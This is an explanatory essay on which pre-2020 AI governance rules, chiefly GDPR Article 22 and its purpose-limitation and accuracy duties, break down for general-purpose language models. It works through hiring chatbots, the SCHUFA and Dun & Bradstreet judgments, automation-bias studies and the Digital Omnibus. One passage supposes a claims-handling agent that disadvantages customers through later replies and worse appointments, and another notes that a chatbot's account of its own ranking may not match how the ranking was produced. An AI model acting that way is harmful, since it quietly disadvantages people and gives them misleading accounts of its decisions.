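# Which pre-2020 AI governance rules broke when general-purpose language models arrived

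## What the older rules assumed and how to tell whether a rule broke

AI governance is the body of laws, regulatory guidance and professional standards that set out how organisations may build and use automated systems. Between 2011 and 2019, bank supervisors, medical device regulators, data protection lawmakers and a few legislatures wrote rules for software that scored, sorted or labelled. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Office workers soon used such chatbots for tasks that the older rules cover, including hiring.

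The rule-makers of the 2010s had fairly specific systems in mind. A credit-scoring system turns a fixed list of facts about a borrower, such as missed payments and outstanding debt, into one number, and the lender refuses applicants who score below a cut-off. A benefits rule engine is simpler. Programmers translate the conditions in a statute into if-then instructions, and the software grants or refuses the claim. An image classifier learns from examples, such as photographs of retinas that doctors have marked as healthy or diseased, and gives a new photograph one of the same labels. These techniques differ a good deal, but they looked alike to a regulator because the maker knew the task in advance and an inspector could count the errors using a few thousand cases with known answers.

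### How a general-purpose model differs

A general-purpose model has no single task of this kind. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term "foundation model", which means nearly the same thing, for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. The paper rejected the term "general-purpose model" because it leaves out that the model is unfinished until somebody adapts it. This makes it hard for a regulator to decide when there is a product to inspect.

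Developers first train a language model on a task they don't value for its own sake. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words in sentences. The text itself supplies the answers, so developers can train on enormous collections without labeling examples by hand. As models grew, they gained abilities that no one had planned. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, and users could give it a new task by describing the task in a prompt. Bommasani and colleagues point out that its developers had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it.

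The person writing the prompt, rather than the maker, therefore now chooses what the system is used for. The same chatbot can summarise a contract and then rank job applicants with no change to the software. Its output is also prose, and an inspector can't count the errors in a summary of a CV by comparing it with a single right version, because none exists.

More organisations also stand between the maker and the person affected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training (further training that refines the model's behaviour), building the model into a system, releasing the system, and monitoring and updating it. Different companies sometimes handle different stages. The report also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that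 combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A typical chain runs from the developer that trains the model, to the product builder that puts it in an application, to the deployer that uses it in its own work, and finally to the individual user.

One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, model provider and chatbot deployer. It starts from 36 large model providers and uses news articles, press releases and company blogs to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without the names that appear only once or twice. The count includes investors, chip makers and universities, so it is a poor guide to how many parties contribute to one chatbot answer. But it suggests that any one of them would find it hard to know who the others are.

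### From 2011 to ChatGPT

| Year | Rules | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | US bank supervisors issue SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models | Deep learning, the technique behind later language models, is gaining ground |
| 2013 | An international forum of regulators defines "software as a medical device" | |
| 2016 | The EU adopts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies from 2018 | |
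| 2018 | California passes a law on undisclosed bots | Google publishes BERT; OpenAI publishes the first GPT model |
| 2019 | Researchers propose model cards; Canada's directive on automated decisions takes effect; the OECD adopts its AI principles; Illinois passes a law on AI video interviews | OpenAI publishes GPT-2 |
| 2020 | | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| 2021 | The European Commission publishes its first draft of the AI Act | The term "foundation model" appears |
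| 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |

The two columns overlap. General-purpose models existed when several of these rules appeared, but engineers mostly adapted them to one task before anyone outside the laboratory used them. Google's search engine relied on BERT by 2021, for example, but it still looked like a search engine to a regulator. The draft AI Act came after 2020, but it belongs with the older rules because its drafters sorted systems by intended purpose (the use that a maker declares), and lawmakers had to rework it for general-purpose models before it became law.

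### Three assumptions and one recruiter

Suppose a recruiter has eighty applications for one job. She pastes them into a general chatbot and asks it to summarize each one briefly and rank them. She reads the top ten and invites four people to interview.

Some recruiters do work roughly like this. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025, and 14 of them discussed ChatGPT among their tools. One asked a chatbot for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description and called the figure "a helpful tip". The researchers sought out people who already used generative AI, so the interviews show how recruiters use it but not how many do. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) also describes language models in use, both by individual recruiters for ad-hoc decisions and at scale in recruitment pipelines.

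Under the fixed-purpose assumption, rule-makers expected a system to have one use, known before it entered service and unchanged afterwards. The developer of the recruiter's chatbot sold a general assistant. It became a hiring tool when she typed her request and stopped being one when she asked for help with a slide deck. If a law requires makers of hiring software to test it for bias before sale, the developer can reply that it makes no hiring software, and no one else was in a position to do the test before the sale. This problem arises more from the general chatbot than from the model underneath. If a software company builds a screening product on the same model and markets it to personnel departments, the product has a declared purpose, and the company can be required to test it for that purpose.

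The identifiable-decision assumption is that one can point to the moment when a system decides something about a person. The chatbot rejected nobody, and the recruiter would correctly say that she picked the four. Yet seventy applicants lost their chance when she stopped reading at ten, and most of what she knew about the other ten came from summaries. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring for this reason. A recruitment director told them that his team made no real hiring decisions with AI, but also that AI generated the team's interview questions and scoring rubrics from the job description. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check whom her filter had removed.

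A closer look may still reveal the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, treats a decision as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment explain that an online form that turns away everyone without the right to work therefore makes no decision, because it only enforces a fixed rule. A system that scores or ranks candidates can make one, even if the employer calls it decision support. The ICO's wider report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes from conversations with over 30 employers that many probably rely on solely automated decisions. These employers had volunteered to talk, and the tools were mostly part of an official hiring process, whereas a regulator is much less likely to see how one recruiter uses a chatbot.

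The single-deployer assumption is that one organisation knows the system, controls its use and can answer for it. But the recruiter's employer does not know what data the developer trained on, and the developer does not know that the vacancy exists. If another company built the product that connects them, it may have written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's input. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that every organisation in the chain can add such instructions, and that deployers and users will often not know about those added by others.

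Faults can also arise from how components interact. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks that arise when several suppliers' technologies interact and that appear only once the regulated user deploys the system. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) give the example of a résumé parser that is unbiased by itself but contributes to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. They argue that older American employment law assumes the employer controls hiring from end to end. They also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the parties cooperated. They draw that conclusion from literature and legal texts, and nobody has shown it by trying to audit a fully cooperative chain. Much of their argument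 also applies to hiring software that doesn't use a language model. Lenders were buying credit scores from outside firms long before 2011, so the assumption of end-to-end control was already questionable when the rules were new.

### How technology outruns a rule

Lawyers met the same kind of trouble with railways and computers. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) concludes that such episodes arise when a technology lets people do things they could not do before. She writes that rules come with "explicit and implicit assumptions as to what is possible". When those assumptions fail, a legislature may need to pass a special law for the new activity. The existing rules can also go wrong in several ways.

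Older rules may become uncertain. Sometimes nobody can say whether a new thing falls inside an old category, and sometimes the category can now refer to more than one thing. Until in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule that gave custody to the "mother" was clear. Afterwards, the word could mean two people. Similarly, the "user" of an automated system may now be the product builder, the employer or the recruiter.

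Rules may also be over-inclusive, covering conduct unrelated to their goal, or under-inclusive, missing conduct that their goal plainly covers. If a park bans vehicles to keep the place quiet and clean, the ban would cover an imaginary car that makes no noise or fumes but miss a noisy one that flies overhead. Rules can also become obsolete, and Bennett Moses gives three causes: people may abandon the regulated conduct for something else, the facts that justified the rule may change, or the rule may become too costly to enforce. For example, an 1872 California provision conclusively presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. That was defensible while nobody could test paternity, and the state changed the provision in 1980 to allow blood tests as evidence.

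Her account also bears on whether drafters are to blame when a rule fails. A careful drafter can reduce ordinary vagueness, for instance by saying whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but no drafter can write a definition that settles how a rule applies to a technology nobody foresaw. Technology-neutral wording helps only up to a point. So if a 2018 rule fails when applied to a chatbot, it was not necessarily badly written.

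In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do; by the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. It also points out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways of keeping a technology controllable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is more fundamental than the problem of sequence Collingridge stressed, and that it should include uncertainty explicitly. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI: acting early may entrench measures that do not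 work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

The rules of the 2010s do not fit this picture well, because the people who wrote them understood the credit scores and classifiers they were regulating. General-purpose language models later took over some of the same jobs, but the rules were based on how the earlier systems worked.

### The test and the five outcomes

A rule can stay in force for years without doing anything. Three questions help to tell whether that has happened:

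1. Does the rule still reach the conduct it was written for?
2. Can the people under the duty carry it out?
3. When they carry it out, does that still protect anyone?

A rule has broken if the answer to any of these is no.

An imaginary law might require employers to tell applicants when software decides on their application, and to explain how. It would not cover the recruiter with the chatbot if courts treated her as the one who decided. If it did cover her, her employer would have to explain how the model weighed eighty applications, which nobody at the firm could do accurately. The firm might then add a sentence to its privacy notice saying that it may use AI tools. This could satisfy a lenient reading of the law, but a rejected applicant would learn nothing from it. The ICO found similar notices in practice. Employers often gave only general information about their tools, or only a reference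 to a third party's privacy policy.

The questions about reach and protection are similar to two in Bennett Moses's checklist, where law reformers ask whether each rule applies to the new activity and whether that result serves the rule's purpose. Her scheme has no separate category for duties that nobody can perform, but one is needed here because so many of the older AI rules require organisations to test, document or explain a system. A rule that covers too much is a nuisance, but it does not count as broken, because it may still work for the people it was meant to protect.

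A separate question is what happened to a rule once the new models arrived. There are five possible outcomes, and each has a precedent among the older technologies that Bennett Moses discusses.

| Outcome | Meaning | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The rule works as written | Traffic rules apply without difficulty to cars with electric windows |
| Stretched | Courts or regulators keep the rule working by reinterpreting it | Many American courts adapted an evidence rule for original business records so that it let in computer print-outs |
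| Amended | The rule-maker changes the text | In 1970 the United States added computer data to the documents that parties to a lawsuit must disclose |
| Carved out | An authority excludes the new case from the rule | Courts exempted commercial rights over land, which railways needed, from a ban on transferring such rights |
| Bypassed | The rule is still in force but misses the conduct | The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 compensates copyright owners for copying on digital tape, and most copying moved to the internet |

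Only a rule that held passes all three questions without help. A stretched rule would have failed on its literal wording, and it lasts only as long as the new reading does. Amendments and carve-outs are easy to find because they leave a dated public record, but a carve-out may leave the conduct with no rule at all. Bypassed rules are the hardest to identify because no court strikes them down and no legislature debates them. The evidence has to come from practice, through interviews such as those with the recruiters or through a regulator's inquiries. Parts of a single law can also have different outcomes, as when a duty to give notice holds but no one can meet the duty to explain.

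## GDPR Article 22: the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, and gives rights to the person the data describe. Article 22 gives that person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Of the three assumptions, Article 22 depends most on the identifiable decision, because it cannot apply without one.

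### The elements of the article

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold. The first is that there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) extends it to a "measure" and gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and e-recruiting without any human intervention. So the drafters had hiring in mind in 2016, though they probably pictured something like a filter on an application form.

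The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the GDPR's word for using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's work, finances, health or reliability. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 prevent a company from avoiding the rule by having a clerk press a button, which a literal reading of "solely" would allow. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. It remains unsettled how much attention the reviewer must give each decision.

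The last condition is that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a benefit. Refusing someone a loan or a job usually doesn't change their legal rights, but it can affect them just as much.

A controller may still automate such a decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, the controller also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In hiring, an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing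 can hardly consent freely, and an employer with only eighty CVs to read will struggle to show that automation is necessary.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a ban with exceptions or a right that a person has to invoke, which would let a company automate until somebody objects. The difference matters because an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her will never object. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it.

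Other articles require controllers to inform people about these decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask a controller whether it makes such decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences. The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers, so a company whose decisions fall outside it can usually avoid explaining them.

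### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself count as a decision.

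The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on the score. It found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The automation condition was easily met, since scoring is profiling and no human takes part in it. The court's reasoning focused mainly on the score's effect. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases, so the score played a determining role.

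The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one, but it would generally not have the information to give it. The single-deployer assumption fails in this situation, so the judges placed the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score was produced.

As a result, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts because the German provision regulates the use of scores, not their production.

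The reasoning is narrower than it looks. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. If a lender treated the same score as one factor among many, it might not count as a decision. The legal status of a system's output therefore depends on how other people use it, which the system's maker may have no way of knowing.

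### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must learn

The second judgment arose from an Austrian mobile operator's refusal to give a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and in October 2019 a federal court confirmed that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that this explanation was sufficient, even though the agency had added nothing to it since. The information CK had received also contradicted the assessment, because it showed that her credit standing was very good.

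An expert appointed by the Viennese administrative court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation that an ordinary person can use. However complex the system is, the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The judgment suggests that the controller could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A controller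 that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

Suppose that Article 22 applies and one of the eighty applicants from the earlier example asks why the chatbot ranked her forty-third. She could not learn the reason from the model's parameters, and under the judgment the employer does not have to send them. The recruiter could ask the chatbot to explain the ranking, but its fluent answer would be new output and may not describe the computation that produced the ranking. An employer who passed that answer on could, like Dun & Bradstreet, be giving an explanation that does not match the result.

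A more promising approach is to show how changed data would alter the result. The employer can remove a two-year gap from the CV, run the ranking again and see whether the applicant moves up. This requires no access to the inside of the model, but the prompt, the other seventy-nine applications and the version of the model must stay the same. A chatbot can also rank the same list differently on two attempts, so one rerun proves little. A software company that sells a screening product could build such a test, but a recruiter working in a chat window probably couldn't do it well. She would still be in breach, since complexity doesn't excuse her employer, and the applicant would still have no explanation of the ranking.

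### Four uses of a language model

Neither judgment concerned a language model, so what follows applies their reasoning to cases that the CJEU has not decided.

| Use | The text of Article 22 alone | With SCHUFA's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks job applicants | Reaches rejection with no human involved | Also reaches a ranking that recruiters follow almost every time |
| The model summarises a file for an official | Does not reach | Reaches only a summary that in practice settles the case |
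| The model advises a person, who then acts alone | Does not reach | Does not reach choices about the person's own affairs |
| An agent takes a chain of small steps | Reaches a step with a serious effect of its own | May reach an earlier step that determines the outcome |

The recruiter read ten of the eighty applications, and a court may well regard her choice about those ten applicants as human. Nobody considered the other seventy after the chatbot ranked them, so the ranking determined their rejection just as SCHUFA's score determined OQ's. The CJEU's broad view of what counts as a decision does not depend on the number of companies involved, and the British regulator has also said that a ranking can be a decision. An employer could fairly object that part of the reasoning in SCHUFA concerned a gap in protection between two companies, whereas here one firm both produces the ranking and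 acts on it.

Article 22 is harder to apply to a summary than to a score. Suppose an official who handles disability claims receives a two-page summary instead of the two-hundred-page file. The model has left out a consultant's letter, and the official refuses the claim without seeing it. The omission may have decided the matter, but the summary contains no score or recommendation for the official to draw strongly on, and it may not be profiling if it only condenses the file. To rely on SCHUFA, the claimant would have to show that such summaries regularly settle cases. The Wiesbaden court could observe that low scores led to refusals, but there is no similar evidence for an omitted letter unless somebody keeps both the file and the summary and compares them.

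Article 22 does not cover advice given to the affected person. Someone might ask a chatbot whether she qualifies for a housing benefit, be told that she doesn't, and never apply. The consequences may be as serious as those of a refusal, but she made the decision herself. The authority made none, and neither, in the ordinary sense, did the chatbot's developer. A landlord who asked the chatbot which of two tenants to accept would be making a decision about someone else. Even then, the SCHUFA judgment relied on a pattern across many loan applications, and one landlord with one flat does not provide such a pattern.

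An agent is a language model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction between them. Suppose an insurer lets one handle claims. It opens a claim, asks for a missing receipt, sets a seven-day deadline, sends one reminder and closes the file. The process is "solely automated" because no person is involved, and Article 22 covers the closing of the file because it denies the customer money. The short deadline may have mattered more, and SCHUFA helps there because the judges refused to treat an influential calculation as merely preparatory. But an agent can also disadvantage someone without any decisive step, for instance by answering a little later each time and offering worse appointments. Article 22 applies based on the effect of a decision, and in neither judgment did the court add up the effects of many trivial ones.

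The SCHUFA ruling stretched Article 22 to cover rankings and some agents, but summaries and private advice largely bypass it.

### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether a person who looks at the model's output really makes the decision. The finding in SCHUFA is some evidence on this, since banks that were free to ignore a low score almost never did. It doesn't show why; the banks may have trusted the scores too much, or the scores may have been good.

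In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The study controlled for CV quality, so differences in quality can't explain the shift. However, the participants weren't filling real jobs, and a recruiter who would face the consequences of a bad hire may look more closely.

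Expertise does not seem to stop people from relying too much on automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors trained in the use of AI worked through written cases with suggestions from a language model. The group given deliberate errors in some cases scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group whose suggestions were sound. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, so this is close to the situation that Article 22 treats as human decision-making. However, the trial was small, and a diagnosis is not an administrative decision.

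However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. It reports three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. The experiments predate the wide use of chatbots and used simple predictions rather than persuasive prose. They also leave open whether people defer too much to advice from either source.

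Together, these studies suggest that a reviewer who sees the model's answer first will often let its mistakes through. They don't show that review is useless, because none of them tested reviewers who had to reach a view before seeing the output, or who had time to read the whole file. But a human's presence is poor evidence that a human made the decision, and the literal text of Article 22 relies on that evidence.

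### Attempts to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. It would have changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to certain decisions into a statement that controllers may make them under specific conditions. The three exceptions would have remained, but the contract exception would have widened to let a controller automate a decision even if a human could also make it. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which prints the Commission's draft with proposed changes, gives legal certainty as the reason. Under the same recital, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

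The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, moved away from this early. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, examined a leaked draft in March 2026. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to the "architecture of Article 22" and the proposed new definition of personal data appeared to be gone, and welcomed this.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes provisions on pseudonymised data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a more detailed German account, covers much the same provisions. Neither mentions a change to Article 22. The mandate most likely leaves the article as it is, since the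 Commission's amendment had already dropped out of the drafts, but the mandate's text would be stronger evidence than these two summaries.

The right to an explanation may also change through the rules on access requests. According to KIberblick, the mandate would make it easier for companies to refuse requests that are unfounded or excessive. An earlier version from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), treats a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example when a person offers to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. The company would carry the burden of proof, and repeated requests would not automatically count as abuse. Still, CK could learn how software had judged her only by filing a request, and people in her position might first have to argue about their motives.

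None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate, which could bring back the Commission's version of Article 22.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act removes the general prohibition for non-sensitive personal data, so a controller may make significant decisions by automated means on most of the GDPR's usual legal grounds and no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. The controller must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Significant automated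 decisions based on sensitive data remain prohibited, with narrow exceptions.

The British text is also stricter in one respect. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Britain therefore addresses token human review in statute, while the EU does so only in guidelines. A recruiter who glances at a ranked list may fall under the new articles more clearly than under the old one, but her employer can keep using the list if it gives applicants the required safeguards. The minister can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act.

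### The case for and against loosening

Supporters of a looser rule start from the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract. A bank that approves small loans in seconds could hire clerks to do the same work in days. If "necessary" means that no human could do it, the exception covers almost nothing, and the bank cannot be sure that a service its customers want is legal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council's cuts to the package for leaving such questions to regulators whose "maximalist readings made reform necessary in the first place". That criticism is about the GDPR amendments as a whole, but it fits Article 22 reasonably well.

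The experiments on human review support a second argument against Article 22. If reviewers mostly approve the model's recommendations, a rule that rewards companies for adding a reviewer gives people little protection and encourages companies to pretend that a person decided. It might be better to permit the automation openly and require testing, notice and a proper appeal.

Opponents reply that the prohibition, unlike an appeal, applies without a complaint, and most people who lose a job or a loan because of a ranking will never learn enough to complain. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Widening the contract exception would remove much of the prohibition, because lending, insurance and hiring all involve entering into contracts. The evidence that people defer to machines also weakens the case for appeals,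 because the person who handles the appeal usually sees the machine's answer too, and has the added discomfort of overruling a colleague's system.

The opponents are more persuasive on rankings, which affect many people, most of them unaware of it. The supporters are right that "necessary" needs a clearer meaning, but a legislator could define it for instant, low-value contracts without loosening the rules for hiring. Either way, the Commission's amendment would have changed the law only for uses that Article 22 already covers, so it would neither have helped nor harmed the claimant whose letter was left out of a summary.

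## GDPR purpose limitation, accuracy and controller duties

Article 22 applies only to decisions, but most of the GDPR covers any use of personal data, from a developer copying a web page to a chatbot answering a question about someone. An organisation must specify what it wants the data for, keep them accurate and be accountable for how it uses them. These duties go back to a 1995 EU directive, written when a typical case was a company with a customer database.

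Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, divides the life of a language model into three steps: the developer collects data, the developer trains the model on them, and people apply the model to particular cases. The duty to specify a purpose is hardest to meet during collection and training, and the duty of accuracy once people use the model. The rules on who is responsible for the data become difficult to apply when different organisations carry out the steps.

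### Purpose limitation: training before a purpose exists

Article 5(1)(b) requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with them. If neither consent nor a specific law covers a new use, Article 6(4) lists what the organisation must consider: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of the original collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

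Suppose a woman described her knee operation in a social network's patient group in 2012, and the network now wants to train a language model on old posts. Under the GDPR's compatibility test, this use looks doubtful because the link between the purposes is weak, the post concerns her health, and she could hardly have expected it. But nobody can properly assess the consequences, which the test also considers, because they depend on whether people later use the model to revise anatomy, assess insurance claims or do something else. The test relies on the fixed-purpose assumption, since it compares an old purpose with a new one that somebody can describe.

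A developer that scrapes the public web (copies pages by program) can argue that training was its purpose from the start. It must still specify that purpose, and "training a general-purpose model" gives people little idea of what will happen to their data. Ruschemeier adds that once a developer offers its model to many other companies through an interface, keeping their uses compatible with the original purpose becomes difficult or impossible.

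The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed part of this problem at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that a developer may not know every use of a model in advance. But some of the context should already be clear, so authorities should expect the developer to explain what type of model it is building, what functions it expects the model to have, and whether it plans to sell the model or keep it in-house.

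The EDPB thus stretched purpose limitation to let controllers describe the product instead of its use. Controllers must still do some planning and produce a document that an authority can check. This helps the woman in the patient group much less, and the opinion expressly leaves the compatibility test aside, so it doesn't settle whether the network may use her post.

The GDPR also treats later scientific research as compatible in principle, which might tempt developers to describe training as research. In April 2026 a Council of the EU note proposed defining such research by criteria including independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. Developers would probably struggle to show that training a secret commercial model fits that definition.

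### The three-step test for training

A developer also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6(1). Ruschemeier argues that only "legitimate interest" is plausible for scraping, because a developer can't ask nearly everyone on the internet for consent and has no contract with them. Under the EDPB's opinion, authorities should check this basis in three steps.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The processing must then be necessary, meaning the developer has no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing equally well. If a model trained without personal data would do, the developer fails this step. Authorities should look closely at the volume of data, which is a difficulty for developers because they have generally improved their models by training them on more text.

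Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. The balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, given where they posted the data, the privacy settings there and their relationship with the developer. The knee patient has a stronger case if her group was closed to outsiders. The developer can improve its position by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires. People keep the right to object under Article 21.

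The test is workable because it applies to the training itself and doesn't require a list of every later use. But the balancing step still depends partly on those uses. The EDPB wants authorities to consider whether a generative model could be used for fraud or deepfakes, and what the developer has done to limit such misuse.

In 2023 the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. The EDPB mentions this ruling but does not analyse what it means for training. Any large scrape of the web will contain information about someone's illness or religion, so on a strict reading the three-step test alone cannot make such a scrape lawful.

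### When the model itself counts as personal data

Whether the GDPR applies to a trained language model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB rejects any general rule that models are anonymous because they store numbers rather than a list of people. A model's parameters can absorb information from the training text, and researchers have sometimes been able to extract it. Ruschemeier notes that larger models memorise more of their training data and that memorisation is most common in text that appears several times.

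Under the EDPB's test, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data, even by accident, by querying it. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. A model that passes on a company's internal server may therefore fail once anyone can download it. The developer must show that the model meets the test.

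The answer also affects what follows if a developer trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model itself, with personal data still in it | Authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful |
| Another company deploys the model, with personal data still in it | Authorities consider whether the deployer made an appropriate check that the training was lawful |
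| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The breach should not affect later use, and the GDPR does not apply to operation that involves no personal data |

The last row gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models. It also means a company could take data unlawfully and keep the commercial benefit, although an authority could still punish the training itself.

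### Accuracy without a record

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected. If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, a clerk can change one field, and every later letter will be right.

When asked for a person's date of birth, a language model generates a likely continuation of the text instead of reading a stored field. If the training data contained little about the person, a wrong date can be as likely as the right one. The parameters that produce the date also contribute to answers on many other subjects, so an engineer cannot simply find the wrong date and replace it. Ruschemeier contrasts this with a search engine, whose operator can delete a link. A model generates new text for each question, so correcting one answer does not correct the next.

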